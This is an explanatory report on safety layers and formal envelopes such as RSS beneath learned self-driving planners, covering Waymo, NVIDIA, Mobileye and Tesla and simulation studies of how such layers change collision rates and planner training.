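Existing designs differ in how much the safety layer shares with the planner. The guard of Patiño Idarraga and colleagues uses the planner's detections, with radar as a partial second source that can detect solid objects of any kind. However, the guard looks for obstacles only near the planner's intended path, which also comes from the network. *Perception Simplex* has its own detection algorithm, but a fault in a shared lidar could still affect both layers. The RSS and SFF proposals go furthest in separating the two because they call for redundant perception systems, and under RSS each system should depend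 on a different technology.

Complete separation limits the rules that a safety layer can enforce. A geometric lidar detector cannot tell a red light from a green one or find a painted lane marking, so a layer that enforces rules about lights and lanes needs cameras and, in practice, another learned model. Two models trained on similar recordings may both miss something that those recordings rarely show. Separate perception is most convincing for the rule against hitting solid objects, which is the simplest rule and the one that most needs a guarantee.

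### From a proof to a probability

No sensor is certain to be right, so a guarantee for a real car has to involve probability somewhere. One option is to replace the fixed values in the RSS formulas with probability distributions. Koopman and colleagues reject this because it could give up much of the benefit of a proof. They also object to choosing a "worst case" that is only probably the worst, since this hides the uncertainty without reducing it.

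Suppose a car measures distance ten times a second, each time with a 99.9% confidence interval, a range that has a 99.9% chance of containing the true distance. If the errors were independent, the true distance would fall outside about 36 of these ranges an hour. A single bad measurement usually does no harm, because a better one follows a tenth of a second later, but several in a row could. Averaging more measurements would make this rarer, but Koopman and colleagues point out that a car in an emergency may not have time to collect them.

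The paper's preferred approach is to keep the formulas exact within each μODD and use probability only for whether the car has chosen the right one. This separates what is proved from the judgement about which μODD applies. The car makes that judgement from evidence and prior expectations. For example, a ball rolling into the street makes a child much more likely to appear, so the car switches to a μODD with a very low speed. But the paper leaves the mathematics of switching to future work, so it gives no estimate of how often the car would choose wrongly.

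The original proof still shows that the probability of the car causing a collision in a given hour is at most the sum of the probabilities that each assumption fails during that hour, even if the failures are connected. The weakest assumption therefore largely determines this limit. Perception that fails once in a billion hours achieves little if the brakes fall short of b_min once in a million hours.

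The planner's decisions do not appear in this sum. With shared perception, however, the network's rate of missed objects becomes a term, and engineers have to measure it again each time they retrain the network.

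## Which cars with learned planners carry such a layer?

Waymo, NVIDIA and Mobileye all describe a separate check on their learned planners, but only Mobileye says its check is a published envelope, RSS. The cars on sale with RSS still need a driver who watches the road. Waymo's cars have no driver, and Waymo has not published its check's rules. Most of the evidence comes from blog posts, product pages and a securities filing, which can establish that a component exists but contain little evidence of how well it works.

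### Waymo's learned check

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, published in December 2025, describes a planner built around one large model and a separate validation layer in the car that verifies the planner's path. A fast component of the planner combines camera, lidar and radar data, while a slower vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle ahead is on fire, the vision-language model can prompt the car to turn around even if the lanes beside the fire are clear. A decoder uses both components to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's path.

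In a pure end-to-end network, the parts exchange long lists of numbers with no fixed meaning, so a separate program has little to check a path against. Waymo also trains its model end to end, but the model outputs explicit objects, their attributes and the road layout as well. Waymo says these outputs can be used to validate the car's behaviour while it drives.

In Waymo's system, the decoder that generates the path also produces signals for validating it, so the layer may miss whatever the planner misses, as with the shared red-light detector described earlier. Waymo calls the layer independent but describes no second perception system for it in its posts.

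Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) adds that the layer is itself "AI-based". It checks every proposed path against hard physical limits and traffic laws, using techniques such as reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and reasoning inspired by generative AI. If a path breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop". Waymo does not explain what the limits are, how often the layer intervenes or what the car does next.

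This is a safety layer, but it is not known to enforce a formal envelope like RSS. Suppose a car follows another at 20 metres per second with a gap of 30 metres. With the standard values used earlier, RSS requires 40.4 metres, so the car must brake even if the front car is driving steadily. A learned check could predict that the front car will hold its speed and let the planner continue. That prediction might be right almost every time, and the car would drive more naturally. But engineers would have to measure how often it is wrong, because they could not derive a guarantee from it.

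If a neural network decides when a hard limit applies, the safety check is still difficult to verify. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) also depends on perception, but once it has the positions and speeds, it uses arithmetic that anyone can check. Sha's Simplex principle requires a supervising program simple enough to verify, whereas a learned check is more like a second opinion. Waymo's crash statistics cover the whole system, so they cannot be used to measure how much the safety layer contributes.

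### NVIDIA's parallel stack

NVIDIA's safety system, Halos, covers chips, operating software, training data and simulation as well as the driving software. When NVIDIA launched it in March 2025, Marco Pavone, its lead researcher on automated vehicles, said that end-to-end systems "preclude traditional compositional design and verification". Traditionally, engineers check each module against its own specification and then combine the results. An end-to-end model has no separately specified modules to check, so NVIDIA runs a modular system alongside it.

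A diagram in NVIDIA's overview of Halos (2025) shows this arrangement, with an end-to-end model next to a modular stack for perception, prediction and planning. The car's controls receive either a "validated" plan from the end-to-end model or a fallback plan, presumably from the modular stack. The diagram also shows safety guardrails and a signal for anomalies and uncertainty.

This is a form of selection, but NVIDIA does not give the rule for choosing between the two plans. The rule matters because different tests catch different mistakes. A test of the model's uncertainty could catch an unsure planner but miss one that is confident and wrong. A minimum-distance rule would catch a confident planner driving too close, as long as perception was right.

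The Mercedes-Benz CLA is the clearest example on sale. Its driver-assistance software, NVIDIA DRIVE AV, pairs an end-to-end system with a "parallel classical safety stack", according to Kani in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*. The second stack is meant to provide redundancy in sensing, planning and execution, and Kani also describes it as extra protection for cars that use Alpamayo models. Redundant sensing would help with the shared failures described earlier, but Kani does not specify which sensors and software both stacks use.

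Euro NCAP, Europe's independent car safety programme, named the CLA the best performer of the 49 models it tested in 2025. Euro NCAP's scores combine crash protection with features such as automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping, so the award is only weak evidence of how well the classical stack performs on its own.

It is unclear whether SFF is still part of this system. On its current product page, *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, NVIDIA says only that Halos pairs Alpamayo with "independent safety checks". Its main page on Halos refers to a combination of classical and end-to-end models. Neither page names SFF, and neither do the launch announcement, the 2025 overview or Kani's account of the CLA. NVIDIA has documented SFF for engineers who use its software, so the classical stack may well contain it, but the company does not confirm this.

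More cars with NVIDIA technology are planned in Europe. Mercedes-Benz extended its partnership with NVIDIA on 16 October 2026. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Mercedes-Benz extends Nvidia partnership for automated driving* that the two companies named Level 4 driving as a development objective. At Level 4, a car needs no human to take over within set conditions. Bolt, a ride-hailing company, wants at least 25,000 Level 4-capable cars from Lucid and plans to start collecting data in Madrid in 2027, if regulators agree. Volvo Cars, Volkswagen's commercial vehicle division and the truck developer Einride also have projects. Potter reports in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* that none of these projects was a full commercial service in late October and most still needed approval.

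All of these projects use Hyperion, NVIDIA's set of computers and sensors. Carmakers can combine Hyperion with NVIDIA's driving software or their own, so a car built on it doesn't necessarily have NVIDIA's planner or its checks. NVIDIA presented Halos SAFE at the same event. Potter describes it as a framework that gathers results from simulation, road trials and fleet monitoring into evidence for regulators, and it doesn't add a check inside the car.

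### RSS in Mobileye's products

Mobileye's annual report for 2025 names RSS in four products. Surround ADAS assists drivers on motorways. SuperVision assists them on more kinds of road and lets them take their hands off the wheel, but they must keep watching the road. Chauffeur is meant to let the driver look away, and Drive is meant to operate without a driver. The report lists only SuperVision as commercially deployed.

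By the end of 2025, Mobileye had delivered over 350,000 SuperVision systems to the Chinese brand Zeekr, Polestar and others. In total, 230 million vehicles have Mobileye driver assistance, but most have simpler products, and Mobileye's descriptions of those do not mention RSS.

In SuperVision, RSS "constrains the driving decisions". Carmakers can customise how the car drives, including when it gives way, while the safety-critical software stays the same. Mobileye has published the RSS rules in a paper and a programming library, and a Chinese industry standard is based on them. But an outsider would also need a particular car's limits to check it, such as b_min and the response time, and the product descriptions do not give these.

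The learned share of the planner above RSS probably varies between generations. The annual report describes a mixture of modular and end-to-end designs, and lists a method for training the planner in simulation among Mobileye's newest innovations. Simulated cars, pedestrians and buses interact on maps of real roads, which can produce billions of hours of practice overnight. SuperVision went on sale in 2021, so many of the systems already delivered may have started out with a different planner.

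Mobileye is also adding a language-based component that does not directly control the car. According to Mobileye's *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026), the model interprets complicated scenes and advises the planner but outputs no path, and "formal safety layers" govern the part of the system that makes safety-critical decisions.

Schwiger (2026) gives the example of a police officer who blocks a lane and signals to the car in *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*. The fast part of the system, which handles steering and braking dozens of times a second, will avoid hitting the officer. The slower part can recognise the signal as an instruction and shift the planner's priorities, perhaps making it more cautious or more willing to yield. If the separation works as described, misreading the signal could make the car drive oddly but could not loosen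 the RSS limits.

Mobileye aims for zero crashes caused by driving decisions. This target is based on the RSS guarantee, so it depends on the same conditions. Mobileye sets a separate target for perception errors.

Driverless use of RSS is mostly still at the testing stage. Mobileye (2026) reported in September that vehicles with Drive held more than 60% of Germany's valid Level 4 testing permits. Volkswagen's electric van, the ID. Buzz, is one of the vehicles designed for Drive. But in October Volkswagen also showed an automated ID. Buzz built on NVIDIA's Hyperion, so a vehicle's model may not be enough to identify its planner or safety layer.

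In March 2026 the certification company TÜV SÜD recommended Mobileye's safety management system for Level 4 after a year-long review. According to Mobileye (2026), the review covered processes, policies and the division of safety responsibilities. The recommendation is useful evidence about how Mobileye develops its cars, but it does not certify RSS.

### Tesla, Wayve and the truck developers

Tesla's *Article 39* is part of the company's case for European approval of FSD (Supervised), its driver-assistance system. It explains that the system does not fit an existing UN regulation because a neural network at its core learns to imitate good human driving. It describes collision avoidance, safe distances and obedience to traffic rules as "natural emergent properties" of this learning. This description does not establish whether Tesla also runs explicit checks beneath the network.

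Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* groups Tesla with Wayve, which develops driving software, and Waabi, which develops automated trucks, because all three are building end-to-end models. This describes how their planners work, but not any checks there might be beneath them.

Einride's next trucks will use Hyperion, and Potter reports that the company is combining it with Halos and Alpamayo for training and validation. It is unclear whether Halos will also check the planner on the road.

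### The dispute over an outside check

Waymo calls its validation layer "non-negotiable" for expanding Level 4 driving safely. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs its onboard software, told Axios that even the best models hallucinate, and that a car cannot start over after a mistake. He said Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and that they "are not able to meet our safety bar". Waymo is in a good position to know, but it has not published the comparison. Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants for the industry would favour Waymo because of its head start.

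The opposing view is that a network can learn judgements that nobody could write down as rules. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's driving software, argues that the company's AI learns subtle value judgements from real driving, according to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. For example, a driver passing a cyclist has to weigh the cyclist's comfort against crossing the centre line, and the right balance depends on the road.

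Waymo accepts much of this argument. It has replaced many small modules with a few large models and prefers to let data, not "brittle human priors", determine what is relevant. The companies therefore disagree more about whether anything should be able to overrule a planner than about how to build one.

Thirumalai's point about hallucination is a good reason to have a check, but it also applies to Waymo's learned check. It supports a simple check with fixed rules, such as RSS, more strongly than it supports a second learned system.

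The best objection to any check is that it makes mistakes too. Suppose a planner does something dangerous once in a million hours, and a check catches every case but also brakes needlessly once in 10,000 hours. The car brakes needlessly about a hundred times for each danger it avoids. If the planner became ten times safer, the ratio would be about a thousand to one. With a good enough planner, the check could cause more harm than it prevents.

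A company that relies on this objection has to show that its planner is that good, and Tesla's evidence does not yet do so. Tesla cautions that its statistical comparisons are observational and that other differences between the groups could still affect them. The comparisons also involve a network with a human supervisor, who is another kind of outside check, and removing that person strengthens the case for an independent safety layer.

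The table covers the systems whose makers describe them in most detail.

| Company and system | Planner | Check on the planner | Are the rules public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's driverless cars | Large learned model with a vision-language component | Separate learned layer that checks physical limits and traffic laws | No |
| NVIDIA DRIVE AV, in the Mercedes-Benz CLA | End-to-end model | Parallel classical stack | No; SFF is public, but its use here is unconfirmed |
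| Mobileye SuperVision, in cars from Zeekr, Polestar and others | Mixture of modular and end-to-end designs | RSS | The formulas are; each car's limits are not in the product descriptions |
| Tesla FSD (Supervised) | Neural network that imitates human driving | Human driver; explicit checks unclear | Unclear |

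## How much do envelopes reduce crashes by end-to-end models?

In simulation, rule-based safety layers have cut some kinds of collision by 30% and others by as much as 95%, but the cars also drove more slowly or got stuck more often. The most informative tests compare the same trained planner with and without the layer, so that any difference comes from the layer and not from retraining.

### Five rules beneath TransFuser v6

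The clearest comparison comes from an August 2026 study by Patiño Idarraga and colleagues. Their guard replaces any forbidden command from TransFuser v6 with the nearest permitted one, as in the red-light example, and leaves the trained network unchanged. Four of its five rules limit throttle and brake: the car must stop for obstacles on its planned path, keep to the speed limit, stop at red lights and give way to pedestrians. The fifth limits steering. Sideways acceleration in a bend grows with the square of speed, so a car going twice as fast may steer only about a quarter as sharply.

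The obstacle rule uses the RSS stopping distance without the term for acceleration during the response time. Omitting that term would cut the standard 40.4-metre gap to 35 metres. The shorter gap makes sense here because the guard also blocks the throttle whenever an obstacle on the path is not clearly pulling away.

The tests ran in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, on 100 pairs of short routes from the benchmark in *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026). Both routes in a pair use the same stretch of road and traffic. One is familiar from the planners' training, while the other adds or changes something, such as replacing a pedestrian with an animal or removing the cones from a construction site. Seven learned planners had success rates 22.8% lower on average on the unfamiliar routes.

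Some of the failures were basic. The four strongest planners' scores fell from around 100 to zero when a wall, usually printed with a photograph of a road, blocked their way, even though one of the planners had lidar. Another planner received the exact position of every object from the simulator, but its score still fell from perfect to zero when the cones disappeared from a construction site. A safety layer is well suited to such cases because it only has to detect that something solid is in the way.

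The table compares TransFuser v6 with and without the guard. The collision and speed figures are for the unfamiliar routes.

| Measure | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, unfamiliar routes | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Driving score, unfamiliar routes | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Pedestrian collisions | 6.3% of routes | 3.0% |
| Collisions with layout objects, such as walls | 15.0% | 7.7% |
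| Vehicle collisions | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Breaches of minimum speed | 72.3% | 92.0% |
| Success rate, familiar routes | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Driving score, familiar routes | 90.2 | 86.7 |

Each route ran with three random seeds, for 300 runs per column, so pedestrian collisions fell from about 19 to 9, collisions with layout objects from 45 to 23, and vehicle collisions from 14 to 10. The drop in layout collisions is hard to explain by chance, but the drop in vehicle collisions could easily be due to it.

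The comparison is also not fully controlled. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues ran the guarded planner themselves but took the unguarded scores from the benchmark's public leaderboard. Both planners used the same network, but CARLA runs differ even with the same seed (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026, *Beyond Infraction Scores*), so some of the difference in scores may come from the simulator.

The guard made driving slightly worse on familiar routes. It can only remove options from the planner, so when the planner is already driving well, an intervention can only hinder it. The decline was larger on Bench2Drive, an older benchmark of familiar situations, where the driving score fell from 94.5 to 89 and the success rate from 99.0% to 94.8%.

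### Why success rose and the driving score did not

The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5, hitting a vehicle by 0.6 and hitting a static object by 0.65. Running out of time in a scenario multiplies it by 0.7, so a long delay lowers the score nearly as much as hitting a wall. The success rate is the share of routes completed without an infraction.

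Suppose a planner hits a hay bale on each of two routes but finishes both. Each run scores 65, and neither is a success. With a guard, the car stops both times. On one route the way clears and the car finishes, scoring 100. On the other it gets stuck 40% of the way along and scores 40. The average driving score rises only from 65 to 70, while the success rate rises from zero to 50%. Similarly, TransFuser v6 had fewer collisions, but its timeouts rose by 5 to 8 percentage points.

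The Bench2Drive rules, which Fail2Drive follows, leave the penalty for driving below the minimum speed out of both scores, according to *SimLingo* (2025), so slow driving does not count against success. CARLA's own protocol includes the penalty, according to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), so the guard would probably have scored worse under that protocol.

Some Fail2Drive scenes also favour a layer that brakes. When an obstacle blocks the whole road, the simulator removes it after the car has waited for 60 seconds, so a car can succeed just by stopping. On a real road the obstacle might stay, and the car would need a way round it. The guard cannot provide one, and in one scene it blocked a detour through the oncoming lane and the run timed out.

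Patiño Idarraga and colleagues argue that the driving score undervalues their guard, and tests by Bulat and colleagues support them. In these tests, two parked cars left a gap too narrow for any car to pass. SimLingo, a language-based planner, drove into the blockage in all 12 runs and averaged a score of 52.2. TransFuser v6 stopped all 12 times and averaged 39.1. SimLingo earned points for the distance it covered after the contact. Bulat and colleagues propose a measure that gives credit for a clean pass when the car fits and for a stop when it does not. This measure would be fairer to safety layers, and it would also penalise one that stopped the car when the way was clear.

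### A second planner that can steer

In an October 2026 study, Janssen and colleagues let their layer steer as well as brake. Their software calculates the risk at each point along the path planned by TransFuser++, an earlier network in the same family. Nearby road users, lane markings and junctions all add to the risk, and written traffic rules determine how much. For example, an approaching ambulance makes it riskier to enter a junction even on a green light. If the risk anywhere on the path exceeds a threshold, a second planner takes over and calculates a lower-risk path. The risk values are tuned weights, so the method has no proof like that of RSS.

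In the tests, another vehicle ran a red light, and a collision was likely unless the car reacted. Janssen and colleagues varied the junction, the distance, the other vehicle's speed and whether it was an ambulance, which gave 160 runs. TransFuser++ hit the vehicle in 48 runs on its own and in 5 with the layer, a reduction of about 90%.

But the layer also caused crashes. In seven runs, all at the one junction where the other vehicle approached from the front, the car swerved away from that vehicle and hit a tree or fence. This never happened without the layer. The second planner's path had required a sharper turn than the car could make. Including these crashes, collisions fell from 48 to 12, or by 75%. The guard of Patiño Idarraga and colleagues never starts a swerve, so it cannot cause this kind of crash, but it also cannot steer out of danger.

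The newer TransFuser v6, without a layer, had 8 collisions in the same 160 runs, so it did at least as well as the older planner with a layer. Janssen and colleagues did not test TransFuser v6 with the layer, but the layer could have prevented at most 8 collisions there, compared with 48 with the older planner.

The layer as tested was also not ready for use in a real car, because it received other vehicles' true speeds and lanes from the simulator and ran slower than real time. Every simulation included a vehicle running a red light, so the test could not measure how often the layer would interfere with ordinary driving.

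### SafetyNet on simulated and real streets

The oldest of these studies, *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021), is the only one with results from public roads. Vitelli, Chang and colleagues trained a planner to imitate 300 hours of human driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco. The planner worked from a list of detected objects and a map instead of raw sensor data, so it was not a full end-to-end model.

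A rule-based layer checked whether the car could physically drive each path, whether the path broke a traffic rule such as stopping at a red light, and whether it came too close to where other road users were likely to be. If the path failed, the layer generated alternatives that kept a steady speed, kept a distance or made an emergency stop. It then chose the acceptable one closest to the planner's path.

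In simulations based on 80 hours of recorded driving, the layer cut collisions by 95%, from 91.5 to 4.6 per 1,000 miles. Coming within 5 centimetres of something counted as a collision. Close calls fell by 40%. Harsh braking fell by 92%, which suggests that the planner had braked more harshly than the layer did. The layer again made the car slower, and cases in which it fell well behind the human driver's pace rose by 29.5%.

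Vitelli and colleagues also repeated the test with planners trained on less data. With the layer, collisions stayed close to zero even for planners that had learned from less than 50 hours of driving and crashed often on their own. This is the best experimental evidence that a layer can work regardless of how good the planner is.

The layer did not prevent every failure. In one simulation, the planner had drifted close to the centre line when an oncoming car suddenly changed speed, and the layer could no longer keep a comfortable distance. The layer relied on a forecast of what other road users would do, so an unexpected manoeuvre could make it fail. RSS would instead have assumed the worst behaviour within set limits.

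SafetyNet drove more than 150 miles in San Francisco with safety drivers on board, and the layer was in control 7.9% of the time. That distance is too short to confirm the simulated crash rate, because at 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, a car has an even chance of driving 150 miles without one.

### Few tests beneath language-based planners

Language-based planners also make mistakes that a simple check might catch. In Fail2Drive, SimLingo hit people walking along the road in 87% of runs, and its text often described a car or cyclist that was not there. But few studies from 2025 and 2026 test a rule-based layer beneath such a planner, and their methods differ too much for their results to be combined.

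*SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) presents the design closest to a formal envelope and calls it the first of its kind. A large language model reads a description of the traffic and ranks possible manoeuvres, such as stopping in the current lane. Software translates each manoeuvre into a logical formula, adds traffic rules, and checks the result with a version of Althoff's reachable-set method. The car uses the highest-ranked manoeuvre that passes. If none passes, or the model takes too long to answer, the car follows a fail-safe path. Lin and colleagues stress that the strength of the guarantee depends on how accurately the software predicts other road users' movements.

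*VisioPath* (2025) compares three versions of a conventional planner, one of which uses a vision-language model. All three had the same collision rates without a safety layer, and all improved substantially with one. With the layer, the version that used the language model had 22 dangerous incidents in medium traffic, compared with 73 for the others. *SafePath* (Doula, Mühlhäuser and Sanchez Guinea, 2025) reports up to 70% fewer collisions, but its check is statistical rather than rule-based. It guarantees a safe path with a probability the user chooses. It also hands some decisions to a human, which is not an option in a moving car with no driver.

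Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Steering*, used language in the check rather than in the planner. A vision-language model listed facts about the scene, such as a red light or the distance to the next stop, and fixed rules rejected any path from an end-to-end planner that contradicted those facts. On a set of hard scenes, the planner's score rose from 41.2 to 43.6.

Jain and colleagues then added a control that the other studies lack, which changed the planner's path in the same scenes as the check but without using any facts. The check outperformed this control by 2.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.1 to 4.2, so the facts may have made no difference. When they replaced the model's statements with exact facts, the margin was 3.6 points and the interval excluded zero. The model's statements were often wrong. In the scenes where the check changed the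 path, the stated reason was true in the simulator only 40% of the time.

A similar control would help interpret the Fail2Drive results. The guarded car drove more slowly, and *SimLingo* notes that driving very slowly makes it much easier to react to others. Some of the drop in collisions might therefore have come from lower speed alone. Slowing the unguarded car by the same amount at random moments would show how much.

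None of these studies tests RSS or SFF beneath a vision-language-action model such as Alpamayo, though that combination matters most for cars now in development.

### Average reductions and bounds

Each of these results is an average reduction in how often one planner crashed in one set of scenes. The proofs for RSS and SFF instead bound the crashes that any planner can cause, provided that the proofs' assumptions hold.

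The guarded car would have caused no collisions in the Fail2Drive tests if the assumptions had always held and the rules had covered every hazard. But it hit pedestrians in about 9 of 300 runs and layout objects in 23. In each case, an assumption failed (for example, the car did not detect the obstacle), the rules did not cover the situation, or someone else caused the crash. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues do not report how many collisions had each cause. Those counts would show whether to improve the sensors or the rules.

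The average effect also depends on the mix of scenes. The guard raised the success rate by 10.6 percentage points on unfamiliar routes and lowered it by 1.0 on familiar ones, so it would raise the overall rate only if more than about 9% of routes were unfamiliar. On real roads the share may be much lower. The guard could still be worth having, because a prevented collision matters more than a late arrival, but the benchmark doesn't directly measure its benefit on the road.

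Even a test with no collisions may be too small to show that a system is safe enough for public roads. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) tested a filter on a planner that controls several vehicles using GPT, a network design from language models. Without the filter, collisions occurred in 4, 12 and 15 of 100 cases with three, four and five vehicles, respectively. With the filter, there were none, although it sometimes intervened when no collision would have happened. But a system that has no collisions in 100 random cases could still have a true collision rate as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level, and driving on public roads requires a rate many thousands of times lower.

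The averages still show that the layers catch many real mistakes by learned planners, which no proof about braking distances can establish. They also reveal side effects, such as slow driving and swerves into fences, that a proof about avoiding other vehicles does not cover.

### Waymo's crash record

Much larger figures exist for real roads. According to Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June, reported by Fortune in November 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This result is strong evidence about the system as a whole.

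But the analysis compares Waymo's cars with human drivers, not with the same cars without the validation layer. Suppose Waymo's cars had 18 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 100, an 82% reduction. The layer would have prevented 2 crashes if the planner alone would have had 20, or 42 if the planner alone would have had 60. The cars also differ from human drivers in their sensors and reaction times, and they never drive drunk or tired, so they could crash much less than humans even if the layer did nothing.

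Waymo could estimate how many crashes its safety layer prevents by taking each override from its records and simulating what would have happened if the planner had kept control. This would avoid removing the layer from half its fleet, which would be hard to justify. The result would depend on how realistically the simulator modelled other drivers, but it would compare the same planner with and without the layer. Waymo has not published such a comparison.

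## How does a learned planner change when a safety layer can override it?

If engineers add a safety layer after training, the planner's network stays the same, but overrides put the car in situations the network did not learn to handle. If the layer is active during training, the planner adapts to it and may depend on it. Engineers can try to discourage that dependence by giving the planner a signal for each override, such as a penalty, though few driving experiments isolate the signal's effect. In simulated driving, researchers have seen a planner depend on its safety layer, but have not reported one that manipulates the layer's check.

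### A layer added after training

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues added a guard to TransFuser v6 without changing the network, so the guard could affect only the situations the network encountered. After an override, the car may be slower than the network planned, or stopped in front of something the network does not recognise as an obstacle. If the training data contain few such scenes, the network's next command is less reliable.

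Overrides may lead to repeated braking. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, cite earlier studies in which a planner unaware of its safety layer kept proposing unsafe actions and triggering overrides, known as "chattering".

RSS could produce the same pattern. Suppose a planner has learned from human drivers to follow one second behind the next car. At 20 metres per second, it aims for a gap of 20 metres, but the standard values require 40.4. The planner accelerates at 1 metre per second squared to reach its shorter gap. When the gap becomes unsafe, the planner keeps control for the half-second response time. The layer then brakes at 4 metres per second squared for about an eighth of a second, until the gap is safe again. This cycle repeats about every 0.6 seconds.

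A car can also get stuck. If the network does not recognise a wall, it proposes throttle, and the layer blocks the command. The scene is unchanged, so the network is likely to propose throttle again. The blocked detour described earlier, which ended in a timeout, is a related case.

Engineers can instead fit the layer to the planner. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares RSS with a learned safeguard, each supervising the same hand-built driver model in aggressive simulated traffic. The learned safeguard braked hard 58.3 times per 1,000 kilometres, compared with 92.6 for RSS, and collisions fell from 8.5 to 7.5. A safeguard that accounts for how its planner drives can therefore interfere much less. But it lacks a proof like the one for RSS, and engineers would have to retrain or at least retest it whenever the planner changed.

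### A layer that is active during training

A safety layer can also override a planner during reinforcement learning, and researchers often call such a layer a shield. In a toy example from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), a car learned to drive around a block. With a shield, it never hit a wall and learned faster than without one, even when blocked actions carried no penalty.

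*Safe and Efficient CAV Lane Changing using Decentralised Safety Shields* (2025) found similar benefits for connected vehicles that learned to change lanes. In 100 test episodes, the shielded vehicles had no crashes, while unshielded ones averaged 6.3 in light traffic and 5 in moderate traffic. The shielded vehicles also needed fewer training episodes (13,200 against 19,800 in light traffic). They drove 2.4% faster in light traffic but 2.9% slower in moderate traffic.

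An override can hide the consequences of a bad proposal during training. Suppose the planner proposes full throttle 10 metres behind a slow lorry, and the layer brakes instead, so the car does not crash. If the training software records this outcome as the result of full throttle, the planner learns that full throttle is harmless. If the reward also favours speed, training pushes the planner to drive up to the safety limit and rely on the layer to brake.

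In a lane-keeping task in a racing simulator, Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024, *Safety through Permissibility*) saw signs that a planner can come to rely on its shield. One shield credited each reward to the action the planner had proposed, even when the shield had replaced that action. The car stayed on the road, but the planner often let momentum carry it very close to the right-hand edge. The researchers believe the planner was using the shield as a "crutch" instead of learning the consequences of its steering.

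Their own shield, which assigned rewards to the action the car carried out, produced better driving after only 40 episodes. However, the two shields also used different rules, and the first planner could choose from only five steering actions while the second had a continuous range. The experiment therefore shows behaviour that looks like dependence, but does not prove that the assignment of rewards caused it.

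Training with a layer does not always have this effect. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a car learned to drift around bends while a layer corrected its intended path. The corrections started large and shrank as the planner improved. One likely reason is that poor steering still lowered the planner's reward, because early in training the car strayed far enough from its path to end the episode even with the layer.

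### When dependence matters

Depending on a safety layer is harmless if the layer never fails. Oh and colleagues prove a version of this for a "perfect" layer, one that replaces every unsafe action and leaves every safe one alone. They treat the layer as part of the planner's training environment. A planner that learns to drive as well as possible in that environment, and then drives with the same layer, performs as well as the best planner that never takes an unsafe action, even if it has no information about the layer.

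In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied this principle to four-legged robots that tried to run past each other without colliding or falling. They trained the robots with a safety layer and kept it in place afterwards. In simulation, their robots won more often than those trained by eight other methods.

A real car's safety layer can miss an obstacle or misestimate the road's grip. Suppose it fails to stop one dangerous proposal in a thousand. If the planner makes such a proposal once in 1,000 hours, one gets through about once in a million hours. If the planner has learned to rely on the layer and makes one every hour, one gets through about every 1,000 hours, which is a thousand times as often even though the layer's failure rate hasn't changed. Driving up to the layer's limit would also use up the margin that normally absorbs small measurement errors.

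### Penalties, corrected actions and tests without the layer

The simplest way to account for overrides in training is to subtract a penalty from the planner's reward each time one occurs. Without the penalty, an unsafe action might not lower the reward, because the override prevents its consequences. If the penalty is too large, however, the planner may stay far from the safety limit and drive too slowly.

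Another remedy is to train on the corrected action. Many systems have a second network, the critic, that estimates how good each action is. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the critic on the action the car carried out. In the lorry example, the critic would then associate the safe outcome with braking. But it would still have no data on full throttle and might keep overestimating its value, which is a reason to add a penalty as well. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) benchmarks penalties and corrected actions, separately and together.

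Neither remedy is certain to work, so engineers should also test the planner in simulation with the layer removed. *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages* (Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah, 2021) provides the clearest driving example. Its planner controlled the throttle and brakes of a car following another on a motorway. During training, a rule-based layer enforced minimum braking if the car was 1.6 seconds or less behind the one ahead or the time to collision was 2.5 seconds or less. The planner's reward was reduced by 0.1 for each time step in which the car breached a rule, about a tenth of the maximum reward for a step.

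In an experiment by Kuutti and colleagues, the planner crashed 30 times during training without the safety layer and never crashed with it. They then switched the layer off and tested each planner for 10 hours of simulated driving, in 120 runs. They also repeated the experiment with a deliberately weak network.

| Planner, tested without the layer | Collisions | Smallest gap in seconds | Smallest gap in metres |
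|---|---|---|---|
| Full network, trained without the layer | 0 | 1.53 | 15.3 |
| Full network, trained with the layer | 0 | 1.69 | 13.4 |
| Weak network, trained without the layer | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak network, trained with the layer | 0 | 0.79 | 5.8 |

The weak network learned to drive only when it trained with the safety layer, and it kept that ability afterwards. The layer made little difference to the full network, where one measure of the smallest gap was better with the layer and the other was better without it.

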